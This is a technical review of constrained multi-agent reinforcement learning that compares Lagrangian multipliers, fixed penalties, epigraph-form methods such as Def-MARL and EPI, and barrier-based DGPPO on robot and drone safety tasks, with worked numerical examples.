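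By contrast, a single-agent implementation in the Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO) software library keeps λ from one round to the next, starting at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. Its optimiser, Adam, moves λ by roughly the learning rate at each update if the cost exceeds its limit by a steady amount, so 100 updates would raise λ by about 3.5.

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization* also tested the effect of the slow rate, using teams of three agents in tasks that allow no violations. It trained MAPPO-Lagrangian with two starting values of λ, and also with a learning rate of 0.1, the smallest at which the method did not ignore the constraints. The starting value determined whether the agents concentrated on safety or on the task, and the same value gave different results in different tasks. Fixed penalties in the objective had the same weakness, which would be expected if a nearly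 frozen multiplier acts as a fixed weight. With the learning rate of 0.1, both task cost and safety fluctuated sharply during training.

### Results against methods that ignore the cost

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that have no safety constraint: MAPPO, which trains all agents with PPO and a shared critic; IPPO, which trains each agent independently; and HAPPO, which updates the agents in sequence. The main tests used three MuJoCo robots, each divided among agents in three ways. Further tests used two robot arms that insert a peg into a hole. All results are learning curves from five random seeds.

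MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started with unsafe policies but quickly brought the cost to zero, or almost zero in the peg task. MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO far exceeded the limits, but these three were never trained on the cost. The comparison therefore shows that training on the cost works. It does not show that a multiplier works better than a fixed penalty in the reward.

MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO. Its advantage over MAPPO may come from its sequential updates, which MAPPO lacks. HAPPO is a better baseline than MAPPO for measuring how much reward is lost to the safety constraints, because it differs from MAPPO-Lagrangian mainly in leaving out the cost. Neither MACPO nor MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than HAPPO on any task.

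MACPO's cost fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Gu and colleagues explain that five gradient steps may be too few for MAPPO-Lagrangian to solve the constrained problem early in training, and suggest taking more if necessary. More steps would also let a multiplier that restarts at zero grow larger.

The zero costs on HalfCheetah are a little surprising, because the budget allows about 50 unsafe steps per episode. An adaptive multiplier should fall when the agents stay under budget, which lets them take more unsafe steps if doing so earns more reward. The budget could go unused because a fixed weight is too high, or because staying away from the bomb reduces reward only slightly. MACPO recalculates its multiplier at every update and also reached zero cost, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

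The results on a harder version of ManyAgent Ant are less clear. The corridor is 12 metres wide, its walls fold at an angle of 30 degrees, and the cost limit is 10. Gu and colleagues report that only their two methods learned to respect the constraint. But in the demonstrations published with the code, MACPO is safe in this corridor and MAPPO-Lagrangian is unsafe. One demonstration does not outweigh five training runs, but it suggests that MAPPO-Lagrangian was less reliable on this task than the training curves indicate.

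### Dividing a shared cost among agents

In the Ant tasks, the cost depends only on the position of the body the agents share, so every agent incurs the same cost whether its joints pushed the robot towards the wall or away from it. *SafeDiSTL* addresses this problem in tasks such as carrying a payload past an obstacle with three robots. If all three receive the same penalty when the payload gets too close, they may all back off and get stuck, even though the best response is for one robot to push sideways while the other two keep going.

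SafeDiSTL adds to the cost only when a violation exceeds the worst so far in the episode, and it adds only the difference. If the payload enters the forbidden zone to depths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at successive steps, the costs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, which sum to the worst depth of 0.5. A budget therefore limits the average worst depth, not the number of unsafe steps.

The method then differentiates through a simulator to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the episode's safety margin. If the three sensitivities at the second step are 4, 1 and 1, the robots' shares are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. SafeDiSTL multiplies each share by the cost of 0.3 and by the number of robots, which gives individual costs of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, with an average that is still 0.3.

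Each robot trains on the team's reward advantage minus λ times its own cost advantage. The shared constraint has a single λ, which changes according to the undivided cost, so dividing the cost affects which robots learn from a violation, but the budget still applies to the whole cost. One weakness is that the sensitivities have no sign, so a robot that was pulling the payload away from the obstacle can receive the largest share of the cost because its action had the largest effect.

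SafeDiSTL completed the transport task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. It improved safe success in a navigation task by 11.1% and increased throughput in a traffic task by 50% to 68%.

### Combining the two signals only when agents act

CG-CMARL, a method from *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), keeps task and safety rewards separate even during training. It represents a team as a graph in which each link joins two agents. For every pair, one function predicts the future task reward of a joint action and another predicts its future safety reward, which is negative when the agents collide. All pairs share these two functions, so a team of ten agents, with 45 pairs, needs no more networks than a team of three.

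The agents use the multiplier λ only when they choose their actions, by adding λ times the predicted safety reward to the predicted task reward. In an example from the paper, action A has a task reward of 10 and a safety reward of −5, while action B has 9 and −1. At λ = 0 the agents prefer A. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so they prefer B. The preference switches at λ = 0.25. The agents exchange messages about these totals to find a good combination of actions for the team. A designer can therefore try many values of λ on one trained model, whereas a method that trains on the weighted sum would need a new training run for each value.

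The safety predictions are for agents that consider only the task after the current action, but the actual agents keep weighing safety at every step. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that this makes the method too cautious, because it counts future collisions that the agents would avoid. They propose a version that takes λ as an input so that it can learn the right predictions for each value, but they leave testing it to future work.

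They tested the method on a task in which 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents spread out to cover target positions without colliding. Varying λ in one trained model gave better combinations of coverage and safety than five other methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. The other methods each needed a separate model for every ratio of task to safety reward. The theory assumes that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, which would not hold for the joints of a single robot.

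### Prices that change between episodes or at every step

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, object that Lagrangian methods react only after violations and often make agents too cautious. Their agents share intended positions and signals to yield, and a learned hazard predictor triggers this communication when it is needed. How quickly the safety penalty can respond also depends on how often the multiplier changes. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) examine this in a simulated mobile phone network in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*.

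In this network, each base station has an energy budget and each user has a budget for handovers, which are switches from one station to another. A handover happens only if a user requests a new station and that station agrees to serve the user, so both agents influence the cost. Every station and every user has its own price λ. Unlike Gu and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues subtract these prices inside the reward:

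reward = service − Σ (energy price × energy used) − Σ (handover price × handovers).

One critic learns from this sum, so its predictions can go out of date when the prices change, as in RCPO.

Jeong and colleagues compare two ways of setting the penalty weights. Lagrangian multipliers change between episodes, according to how far each budget was exceeded, whereas virtual queues change at every time slot, rising when consumption exceeds its allowance and shrinking when it falls below. One queue-based method came close to its final performance after a single training episode, while the Lagrangian methods needed more training.

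But a queue takes time to build up, so with tight budgets its price could rise too late to spread consumption over the episode. Rescaling the queue prices removed much of the resulting gap in performance. None of the methods exceeds a budget in operation, because a separate rule blocks any action that would. The prices influence when the network uses its energy and handovers.

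## Penalties and multipliers when no violation is allowed

In the phone network, a separate rule blocks any action that would exceed a budget. A team of drones may have no such rule, so the learned policy has to avoid collisions by itself. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents Def-MARL, a method for training teams under the constraint that no agent may ever enter an unsafe state. Largely the same group proposes another method, DGPPO, in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Both papers argue that fixed penalties and multipliers work badly under this constraint, and both test the claim.

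### Why the multiplier can only rise

Let h measure danger, with positive values in unsafe states and zero or negative values in safe ones. For two discs, h could be the depth of their overlap, or minus the gap between them if they don't touch. The constraint is h ≤ 0 for every agent at every step. To use a Lagrangian method, a designer has to turn this into a budget. Adding up h over an episode won't do, because a long safe stretch would pay for a later collision. The cost is therefore max(0, h), which is zero in every safe state, and the budget is zero. The objective becomes

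J + λ Σ max(0, h),

where J is the total task cost. The multiplier moves in proportion to the slope of this expression in λ, which is Σ max(0, h). The slope is never negative, so no batch of episodes can lower λ.

Suppose the step size is 0.5, λ starts at 1, and three batches have average violations of 4, 2 and 0 per episode:

| Batch | Average violation | λ afterwards, budget 0 | λ afterwards, budget 1 |
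|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |

Five more batches without violations would bring λ down to zero with a budget of 1, but with a budget of zero, λ stays at 4 until the next violation raises it again. The increases caused by the untrained agents' violations are therefore permanent.

In an unsafe state, the policy's gradient contains λ times the gradient of h, so the same violation contributes four times as much at λ = 4 as at λ = 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unstable training of Lagrangian methods to this scaling, because λ keeps growing and each remaining violation causes a larger update.

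One-way growth is not harmful in itself. In the two-route problem with a zero budget, any weight above 4 is an exact penalty, so λ only has to pass 4 and can then stay where it is. λ settles only if the total of all future violations is finite, so the violations have to die out quickly enough. With the entropy bonus, the two-route robot never quite stops taking the short route, so λ keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With a step size of 0.5, it is only about 12.5 after 10,000 updates. If violations instead level off at 0.1 per episode, λ rises by 0.05 per update, or by 500 over the same period.

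Neural networks will often behave more like the second case, because exploration and critic errors keep causing violations. Violations may also be unavoidable from some starting states. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) points out that for complicated systems these states may be unknown. If training includes them, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and λ grows until training breaks down or λ reaches a cap.

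### How the two studies tested this

| | Def-MARL study | DGPPO study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | modified Multi-agent Particle Environments, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | navigation with simulated lidar, MuJoCo, VMAS |
| Main tasks | Target, Spread, Formation, Line, Corridor, ConnectSpread; two HalfCheetah tasks | Target, Spread, Line, Bicycle; Transport; Transport2, Wheel |
| Agents in training | 3 in the particle tasks, up to 7 in Formation and Line and 16 in Target; 2 or 4 for HalfCheetah | 3, then 5 and 7 |
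| Fixed penalty weights β | 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 | several, including 0.02 and 0.1 |
| Scheduled weight | none | starts at 0.01, rises after 50% and 75% of training |
| Nearly frozen multiplier | starts at 1 or 5 | two starting values |
| Moving multiplier | learning rate 0.003 | learning rate 0.1 |

In Target, each agent has its own goal, while in Spread the team must cover a set of goals in any arrangement. In Formation and Line, the agents must space themselves evenly on a circle or a line. In Corridor they pass through a narrow gap, and in ConnectSpread they must also stay within communication range of each other. The DGPPO tasks add car-like steering (Bicycle), pushing a box from the inside (Transport and Transport2) and turning a heavy bar to a target angle (Wheel).

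The fixed-penalty baseline is InforMARL, a method for training teams, with β max(0, h) added to the task cost at every step. For the multiplier baseline, both studies ran MAPPO-Lagrangian with two learning rates for λ. The first, from the official code, leaves λ nearly unchanged during training. The second is higher, and is the lowest rate at which safety affected the learned behavior.

That rate was 33 times higher in the DGPPO study. Most of the difference may come from how the two studies measure violations. Def-MARL's particle tasks raise h by 0.5 on the unsafe side of the boundary and lower it by 0.5 on the safe side, so an overlap of 0.02 counts as a violation of 0.52. The lidar tasks in the DGPPO study have no such shift, so the same overlap counts as 0.02, which is 26 times smaller.

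The formulas for Def-MARL's Target task also allow the safety penalty to be compared with the task cost of waiting. An agent waiting at a distance of 1 from its goal adds 0.011 to the cost at each step, or about 0.0037 after averaging over the team of three. One unsafe step with an overlap of 0.02 adds 0.52β. With β = 0.02 this is about 0.01, the same as three steps of waiting, so this weight penalizes collisions only lightly. With β = 0.5 it is 0.26, the same as 71 steps of waiting in a 128-step episode.

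The researchers trained each method three times per task and tested the resulting agents from 32 starting positions. They reported the total task cost and the safety rate, which is the share of agents that stay safe for the whole episode.

### Which weights failed, and how

In the Def-MARL study, baselines with a penalty weight of 0.02 or a Lagrange multiplier that started at 1 generally had low task costs but frequent violations. Those with a penalty weight of 0.5 or a multiplier that started at 5 were safe but had high task costs. No baseline did considerably better than the others in every environment, so no single weight worked for all the tasks.

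In Corridor, where three agents have to cover three goals on the far side of the gap, one agent was left behind with the two low weights, and the agents ignored the goals with the two high weights. A multiplier of 1 was less safe than a penalty weight of 0.5, which is odd because both multiply the same violation. The two implementations may scale the task and safety signals differently before adding them.

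Def-MARL had safety rates between 97.9% and 99.0% on the six particle tasks, with task costs from 0.117 on Line to 0.324 on ConnectSpread. In the comparison plots, it is about as safe as the most cautious baselines and has a much lower task cost. The moving multiplier had less steady training curves than Def-MARL. It also had the worst results in the three-agent particle tasks, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of the tests with larger teams.

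The DGPPO study found the same pattern. DGPPO was close to 100% safe and had the lowest task cost of the methods that were that safe. The scheduled penalty performed fairly well, but its task cost rose with the penalty weight. On the Line task, it was mostly safe with five agents but not with seven.

Neither new method fully satisfies the constraint. If 2.1% of the agents in teams of three become unsafe, then between 2.1% and 6.3% of episodes contain a violation, depending on how often teammates fail together.

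### Why large weights made the agents timid

According to Zhang and colleagues, the fixed weights failed because adding a penalty changes the objective and therefore the best policy. This is convincing for a weight of 0.02, which is small enough that collisions can be worthwhile, but less convincing for 0.5. Massiani and colleagues' exact-penalty result, which both papers cite, shows that any weight above some threshold leaves the best safe policy optimal. If 0.5 is above that threshold, agents that ignore their goals have failed to find the optimum rather than found a different one.

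Exploration is a more likely cause. The corridor is less than two agents wide, which leaves an agent in the middle less than 0.05 of clearance on each side, and during training the agents choose their actions partly at random. Suppose an untrained agent scrapes the wall for five steps. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is about 1.3. Covering a goal that would otherwise be 1 unit from the nearest agent for 60 steps reduces the task cost by only about 0.22. The agent correctly learns to stay out of the corridor, so it never gets the practice it needs to pass through cleanly. With a weight of 0.02, the penalty is only 0.05, so the agent goes through. Knox and colleagues described the same problem for cars that learn to stay parked.

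The right remedy depends on why large penalty weights cause problems. If they changed the optimum, no amount of training would help. If agents struggle because they face the full weight before they have any skill, a weight that starts low and rises should help. The scheduled penalty in the DGPPO study partly tests this. It was among the three best baselines on Wheel and the best on Spread, but its task cost was still higher than DGPPO's.

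### Subtracting a bound from the task cost

Def-MARL replaces the multiplier with an upper bound z on the task cost. The problem becomes: find the smallest z for which some policy satisfies

max(h, J − z) ≤ 0.

Here h is the worst danger at any point in the episode. The maximum is at most zero only if both terms are, meaning the policy is safe and its task cost is at most z. The smallest z for which some policy achieves this is therefore the lowest task cost of any safe policy. This is the epigraph form of the problem.

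To see how the search works, take three possible policies and score each by max(h, J − z):

| Policy | Task cost J | Worst h | Score at z = 8 | Score at z = 10 | Score at z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Detour | 10 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Stay far away | 14 | −1 | 6 | 4 | −1 |

For each z, the agent picks the policy with the lowest score. At z = 8 the lowest score is 0.3, which is above zero, so no safe policy has a task cost of 8 or less. At z = 10 the detour scores 0, and any smaller z would give a positive score. The answer is therefore the detour, with a task cost of 10. At z = 20 the agent would stay far away, because a bound that is too loose lets it accept a higher task cost for extra safety.

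During training, the policy follows the gradient of h when h is larger than J − z, and the gradient of J when J − z is larger. Changing z can change which gradient applies but not its size, because z is subtracted from J rather than used as a multiplier. Multiplying h by 10 would leave the answer in the example at z = 10, although it could change which gradient the policy follows during training.

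So and Fan introduced this approach for single-agent reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues later adapted it to continuous time. Each training episode starts with a random cost bound z, which the policy receives as an input. After every step, z falls by that step's task cost, so a bound of 10 becomes 8 after a cost of 2. One critic predicts the remaining task cost and another predicts the worst future h. Def-MARL uses PPO to train the policy to reduce the larger of predicted h and predicted cost minus z.

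The agents search for the smallest safe z after training, while they are working. Zhang and colleagues prove that each agent can find its own smallest safe z from local information, assuming that no two values of z lead to the same task cost. The agents then all use the largest of these values. In the experiments, each agent used its own z instead of communicating to find the largest, and this had little effect. On Target, the safety rate was 97.9% without communication and 96.9% with it.

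Because the critic's predictions can be wrong, Def-MARL requires the predicted worst h to be below −ξ, where ξ is a safety margin. On Line, raising ξ from 0 to 0.5 raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% and the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. A designer must therefore still trade task cost for safety when choosing ξ, but can adjust ξ without retraining the agents, whereas changing a penalty weight requires retraining.

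Zhang and colleagues stress that Def-MARL uses the same settings in every environment. The main exception is the largest z in training, which depends on the task. They calculated it from the worst possible cost for the particle tasks. For the MuJoCo tasks, they first trained agents without constraints and doubled the highest cost they saw. On Spread, halving this limit or raising it by 50% made little difference. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%, and doubling it raised the task cost from 0.162 to 0.228. A task cost is still much easier to estimate in advance than a penalty per unit of violation, as So and Fan point out.

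Def-MARL also worked on real drones. Three small quadcopters crossed a corridor and covered their goals safely from all 16 starting positions tested, and a group of seven did so from all nine starting positions tested. These experiments compared Def-MARL with planning methods that use a model of the drones, not with methods that use penalties or multipliers.

### Learning a barrier and separating the gradients

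DGPPO deals with the conflict at individual steps. It first learns a barrier function B, which is negative where the agents are safe and may not rise towards zero too quickly. The condition is

B(next state) ≤ 0.7 × B(current state).

Each step may use up at most 30% of the remaining margin, so if B is −0.5 now, it may be at most −0.35 after the next step. The agent can get closer to danger, but B never crosses zero as long as the agent obeys the condition.

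Barrier functions are hard to design by hand when other agents keep moving in and out of view. DGPPO instead trains a critic, B, to predict the worst future h under the current policy. The paper proves that this prediction, if exact, is a valid barrier function. Random actions would make the prediction less exact, so DGPPO runs each policy twice, once with the usual randomness to learn the task and once without it to learn B. The critic is a graph neural network, which can learn to ignore agents near the edge of its sensing range so that B doesn't change abruptly when one of them disappears.

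Each step then contributes to only one of the two objectives. If the step meets the barrier condition, the training code uses its task advantage as usual. If it doesn't, the code replaces the task advantage with a penalty of ν times the violation. A step that takes B from −0.5 to −0.2 exceeds the limit of −0.35 by 0.15, so its penalty is 0.15ν, regardless of task progress. The weight ν starts at 1 and doubles at 50% and again at 75% of training.

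This amounts to gradient projection, which removes any part of the task gradient that points along the safety gradient. The paper proves that the two gradients are perpendicular if the policy has separate parameters for every state. Neural networks share parameters between states, so the result holds only approximately, and ν still matters somewhat. In one test on Spread, fixing ν at 1 lowered the safety rate, and fixing it at 4 or 8 made the task cost fall more slowly. In another test, values from 1 to 6 all led to the same final task cost, whereas the final cost for the penalty baselines varied with the weight.

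On Transport2, an alternative to the projection that improves the task only when the whole batch meets the barrier condition was safe but had a much higher task cost. With several agents, some step in the batch nearly always breaks the condition. Replacing the learned barrier with h itself lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

Part of DGPPO's advantage may therefore come from the barrier's early warning rather than from avoiding a multiplier. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization* does not test a Lagrangian method that limits violations of the same learned barrier, a test that would separate the two explanations. It does check whether DGPPO benefits from its extra simulation data. Doubling the data for the three best baselines on Wheel helped in some cases and hurt in others, and DGPPO still outperformed all three.

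The Def-MARL study comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. In an extra test on Target, Zhang and colleagues gave MAPPO-Lagrangian the same kind of worst-danger critic as Def-MARL and tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for λ. At 0.1, the agents were unsafe. At 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable and the final task cost was much higher than Def-MARL's. λ kept increasing throughout, which is slightly puzzling because the worst h in a safe episode is −0.5 or lower, and that should reduce λ. The increase could be explained by frequent violations, or by the code replacing negative values with zero.

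### Rescaling the objective

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ should keep a large λ from making the policy updates too large, but So and Fan object that it shrinks the task gradient towards zero. With a positive budget this is temporary, because λ falls once the agents are safe, but with a zero budget λ never falls, so the task never regains its weight in the objective.

Neither multi-agent paper mentions this division for its baselines, but both clip the gradient to a maximum length of 2 for every method. If λ makes the combined gradient 200 long, clipping divides both the task part and the safety part by 100. Both studies also use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts step sizes to the recent size of the gradients. Very large updates are therefore unlikely to explain the unstable curves in these experiments. The safety part more likely overwhelmed the task part, which is the effect So and Fan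 predict for rescaling.

So and Fan tested the PID method of Stooke and colleagues with a cost limit of zero. The original version of that method includes the division. Two of the systems were a simulated one-legged hopper and an F-16 fighter jet flying low through a corridor. The controller had to bring each one to a target region and keep it there without breaking safety limits.

| Method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: stays at target | F-16: safe | F-16: stays at target |
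|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 67.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 3.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 9.2% |
| PID multiplier | 72.4% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Epigraph form | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The PID multiplier kept the jet as safe as the epigraph form did but almost never held it at the target altitude, as one would expect if the task cost had lost nearly all its weight. (100% safety may have been impossible, since the jet may not have been recoverable from some starting states.) Under PID control, only the accumulated part of λ is bound to rise, because the proportional part shrinks as violations do. In practice, So and Fan found that changing any of the three gains only changed how fast λ rose, and there was no oscillation for PID control to damp.

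On a simple system with one position and one speed, a policy trained with a fixed penalty weight of 1 was safe from only 61% of starting states, while a weight of 10 made it safe from all of them with almost no increase in task cost. On the hopper and the jet, the weight of 10 gave policies that were both less safe and worse at the task than the weight of 1, so tuning the weight on the simple system would have led to the worse choice for the other two. So and Fan suspect that the large penalties destabilised training.

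### Capping the multiplier

A cap on λ stops the growth. Once λ reaches the cap, it stays there, so the penalty is fixed and the designer again has to find a weight that suits the task. Neither multi-agent study includes a capped multiplier, but the frozen multipliers and the scheduled penalty are similar, and both studies found them sensitive to the weight.

Wagner and colleagues provide independent evidence. They too observe that multipliers can only increase when the cost limit is zero, which makes the results depend heavily on the starting value. They compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven single-agent tasks from Safety Gymnasium, all with a limit of zero. One of the ten was P3O, whose penalty weight, as they describe it, rises steadily to a fixed maximum. P3O normally penalizes only the cost above the limit, but when the limit is zero it penalizes all cost, so here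 it is a scheduled penalty with a capped weight.

P3O completed a larger share of episodes without any violation than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks. On a speed-limit task with the hopper, P3O's share was 98% and PPO-Lagrangian's was 58%. PPO-Lagrangian's share had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs, so some runs must have been almost entirely safe and others almost entirely unsafe. Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which is the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero. P3O's safe reward was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on three tasks and lower on four. The PID method was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, but its safe reward was negative on five, a failure much like the one on the jet.

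A cap therefore seems to make training more reliable, at least in this comparison, though P3O differs from PPO-Lagrangian in other ways. Caution still lowers reward even with a cap. On the hopper task, P3O had a safe reward of 110, compared with 510 for PPO-Lagrangian and 860 for SB-TRPO.

### Allowing a small number of violations

With a small positive budget, λ can fall again, but only slowly. Suppose the budget is 0.05 violations per episode. A batch that averages 2 violations raises λ by 1.95 times the step size, and a batch without violations lowers it by 0.05 times the step size, so it takes 39 batches without violations to reverse the increase. As the budget shrinks, λ behaves more as it would with a budget of zero.

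A larger budget would let λ recover sooner, but the right size depends on the task. Wagner and colleagues estimate that agents must incur a cost of around 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a pushing task, and well below 1 on the speed-limit and circle tasks. When they raised the baselines' cost limit from 0 to 15, agents on the easier tasks used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, reward improved modestly and safety got clearly worse.

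A designer could also start with a generous budget and tighten it during training, as Zhang and Guo did. Neither multi-agent study tried this or any other positive budget. Since Def-MARL leaves violations in roughly 2% to 6% of episodes on some tasks, a fair test would give MAPPO-Lagrangian a budget that allows the same share of violations and compare the task costs.

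## A 2026 study that adds task cost and collision penalty

The Def-MARL and DGPPO studies report task cost and safety separately. Wang and colleagues adapted the epigraph form to continuous time, where agents may act at irregular intervals. Their training curves combine task cost and safety in a single score, −Σψ, where ψ = ℓ + κ is the task cost plus the collision penalty, summed over an episode. They use this score to compare their method, EPI, with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and others, so the results depend partly on how κ is defined and on whether the other methods trained with it.

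### What goes into the sum

In the particle tasks, discs accelerate across a plane towards their targets. The task cost at each step is the distance to the target, and κ is the sparse collision cost of 10. The goal reward leaves out the graded cost. An agent that waits ten steps at a distance of 1 from its target adds as much to ψ as one step of overlap.

The appendix defines collisions inconsistently. In the text, agents are penalised for overlapping with obstacles or other agents, but the formula includes only obstacles. Two of the six tasks, cooperative navigation and predator–prey, have no obstacles, so under the formula no policy could register a collision in them. The text is probably right, since the only safety requirement in those two tasks is that agents avoid each other.

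In the MuJoCo tasks, the reward is the robot's forward speed, and the safety cost is 1 at each step when the robot is too close to a wall. If κ is this cost, each such step subtracts 1 from the reward. Over a 100-step episode, a robot that runs at speed 3 and is always too close to a wall scores 300 − 100 = 200, while one that runs at speed 1.5 and always keeps its distance scores 150.

### How the score can favour a collision

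Suppose one policy finishes a particle task with a task cost of 25 and one step of overlap, and another finishes safely with a task cost of 40. With a penalty of 10 per step of overlap, their composite costs are 35 and 40, so the policy that collides scores better, even if it collides this way in every episode. The safe policy would score better if the other policy overlapped for a second step, which would raise its composite cost to 45, or if the penalty were above 15.

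The same score can also come from very different behaviour:

| Policy | Average task cost | Overlap | Average ψ total | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 | none | 35 | 0% |
| Brief contact every time | 25 | 1 step in every episode | 35 | 100% |
| Occasional long contact | 30 | 5 steps in 1 episode out of 10 | 35 | 10% |

The violation rate is needed to tell these policies apart. It counts every episode in which κ is ever positive, so a brief graze counts the same as a long overlap. The rate cannot replace the task cost, because an agent that never leaves a safe starting point has a perfect rate. It is also fairly coarse, since even if none of the 100 evaluation episodes has a violation, the true rate could be almost 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

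The total includes ψ once per decision, without multiplying it by the time between decisions, which can vary. An agent that takes 0.3 seconds to cross the edge of an obstacle adds 30 to the total if it decides every 0.1 seconds, but only 10 if it decides every 0.3 seconds. The distance cost also grows with the number of decisions, so comparisons are fair only when all methods use the same timing.

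*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports reward and cost in separate columns, so readers can see how much a combined score would depend on the penalty. On one task, after 10 million steps, MACPO had an average reward of 1,374 and an average cost of 22.0, while MAPPO-Lagrangian had 1,141 and 0.0. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, MACPO would lead by 1,352 to 1,141. With a penalty of 10 its lead would shrink to 13, and with a penalty of 11 it would be behind. If the paper reported only the sum, readers could not recover the reward and cost to try other weights or apply a cost limit.

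### The original benchmark

Wang and colleagues say they use the reward design of earlier work such as MACPO and its Lagrangian baselines. But the benchmark of Gu and colleagues returns reward and safety cost separately, and their plots show them in separate rows. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes MACPO's update as using one gradient for the reward and another for the cost.

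A composite score is also unfair to methods with a positive budget. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are designed to use their budget when this improves the task reward, but the composite score penalises them for every unsafe step, including those the budget allows. The EPI paper formally allows no violations, but it does not state the baselines' budgets.

### Trained on the sum, or only scored by it?

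The EPI paper does not make clear whether the baselines trained on ψ. In its main text, "the reward" refers to the combination of task cost and penalty, and according to the appendix, the environment provides ψ. In the pseudocode for EPI, the environment returns a single number at each step. If MACPO and the Lagrangian methods used that number as their reward, they trained on the composite cost.

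Other passages suggest that ψ was used only as a score. The appendix introduces the summed ψ for performance plots, and one experiment replaces the epigraph form with a collision penalty added to ℓ, which would make little sense if ℓ already contained that penalty. EPI therefore almost certainly trains on the task cost alone and handles the constraint separately. It is unclear which cost the baselines train on, so anyone reusing the comparison should check the reward in the released code.

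In the two-route problem, with its budget of 0.25 contacts and penalty of 10 per contact, a baseline that trains on ℓ can solve its constrained problem perfectly and still score −11.5, worse than the −10 of a robot that always takes the long route. If the baseline trains on ψ instead, the penalty reduces the best multiplier from 4 to zero. Readers could then learn almost nothing about multipliers from a curve labelled "MAPPO-Lagrangian", because it would describe a method with a fixed penalty. With a budget of zero, as in the formal problem, the multiplier could not fall in either case, but a penalty in the reward would slow its growth by preventing some violations.

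The size of the shift depends on the units of the constraint cost. If the baselines count each overlap as 1, the penalty β in their reward is 10 per unit of cost. If they use the collision cost itself, each overlap counts as 10 and β is 1. The best policy is the same in both cases, because the best multiplier without the penalty would also be ten times smaller in the second. But MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier may barely move, in which case it would not adjust to the units. If λ stays at 0.78, the total weight on an overlap is 10.78 in the first case and 17.8 in the second.

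In the MuJoCo tasks the penalty is 1 per unsafe step, so it would leave the best policy unchanged if λ* is above 1. The same holds within a single MACPO update. Subtracting a penalty βc from the reward changes the reward gradient g to g − βb, where b is the cost gradient. MACPO then calculates a multiplier smaller by β, so the step does not change unless the multiplier reaches zero. The recovery step does not use the reward gradient, so the penalty has no effect on it.

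### EPI and its competitors

EPI learns two critics. V_ret predicts the remaining task cost and V_cons predicts the worst future value of the constraint, with positive values meaning a violation. At each state the training code looks for the smallest bound z with

max(V_cons, V_ret − z) ≤ 0.

Neither critic depends on z, so z equals V_ret whenever V_cons is at or below zero. If V_cons is positive, no z satisfies the condition, and the code uses the top of the permitted range, which is 10 in the particle tasks. For example, a state with V_ret = 6 and V_cons = −0.3 gets z = 6, and the agent works on the task. If V_cons were 0.2 instead, z would be 10 and the agent would work on safety. In effect, EPI switches between the two goals according to whether it predicts a violation.

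In one training run on the Target task, z stayed at its maximum in episode 1,000, when the agents were often unsafe. By episode 12,000 the method was switching between safety and the task cost within an episode, and by episode 23,000 it was following the task cost throughout. On two tasks, lowering z from its calculated value by 20% of its range greatly increased violations while reducing the task cost only slightly. Raising z reduced violations but increased the task cost.

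The baselines were MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, Def-MARL, a barrier-function method and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic. EPI had the best composite score in both groups of tasks, and nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every task. Wang and colleagues describe MACPO as too cautious, with agents that retreated into corners instead of heading for their targets. They attribute the Lagrangian methods' results to unstable training. The results are averages over eight random seeds, presented as plots. They do not say whether the "cost" in the plots of cost against violations includes κ. If it does, a collision counts against a method on both axes.

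Def-MARL, which the EPI paper calls EPPO, often got stuck at poor solutions. Wang's group attributes this to starting each training episode with a random bound z, which adds noise because the policy's gradient at a given state then depends on z. But the policy receives z as an input, so it is supposed to behave differently for different bounds. A loose bound should make the agents more cautious than necessary, which lowers the training score even if the method is working as intended. However, the EPI paper reports that choosing z properly after training did not fix the learned policy, so this effect on the training score probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

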